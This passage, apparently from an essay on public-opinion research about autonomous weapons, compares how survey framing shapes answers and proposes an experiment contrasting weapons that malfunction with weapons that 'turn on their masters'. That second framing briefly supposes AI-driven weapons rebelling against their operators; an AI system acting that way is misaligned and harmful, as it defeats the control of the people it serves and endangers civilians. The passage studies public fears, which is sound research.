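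The two groups differ in nationality, age and much else, but most of the contrast between them probably comes from the questions they were asked. A student who has to invent a terrible future needs a plot, such as a rebellion, while someone choosing between two drones over a village is making a practical decision and wants to know which is more likely to hit the wrong house.

Carpenter's criticism of Horowitz provides most of the design for an experiment that the research still lacks. She listed weapons that go haywire and weapons that turn on their masters as two ways of frightening respondents. Researchers could describe each to a different group, keep the number of deaths the same, and ask what should happen next. If people who read about the malfunction wanted better testing and people who read about the rebellion wanted a ban, then confusing the two fears would affect policy. If both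 groups gave the same answers, the distinction would still matter to engineers, but much less to anyone predicting public opinion.
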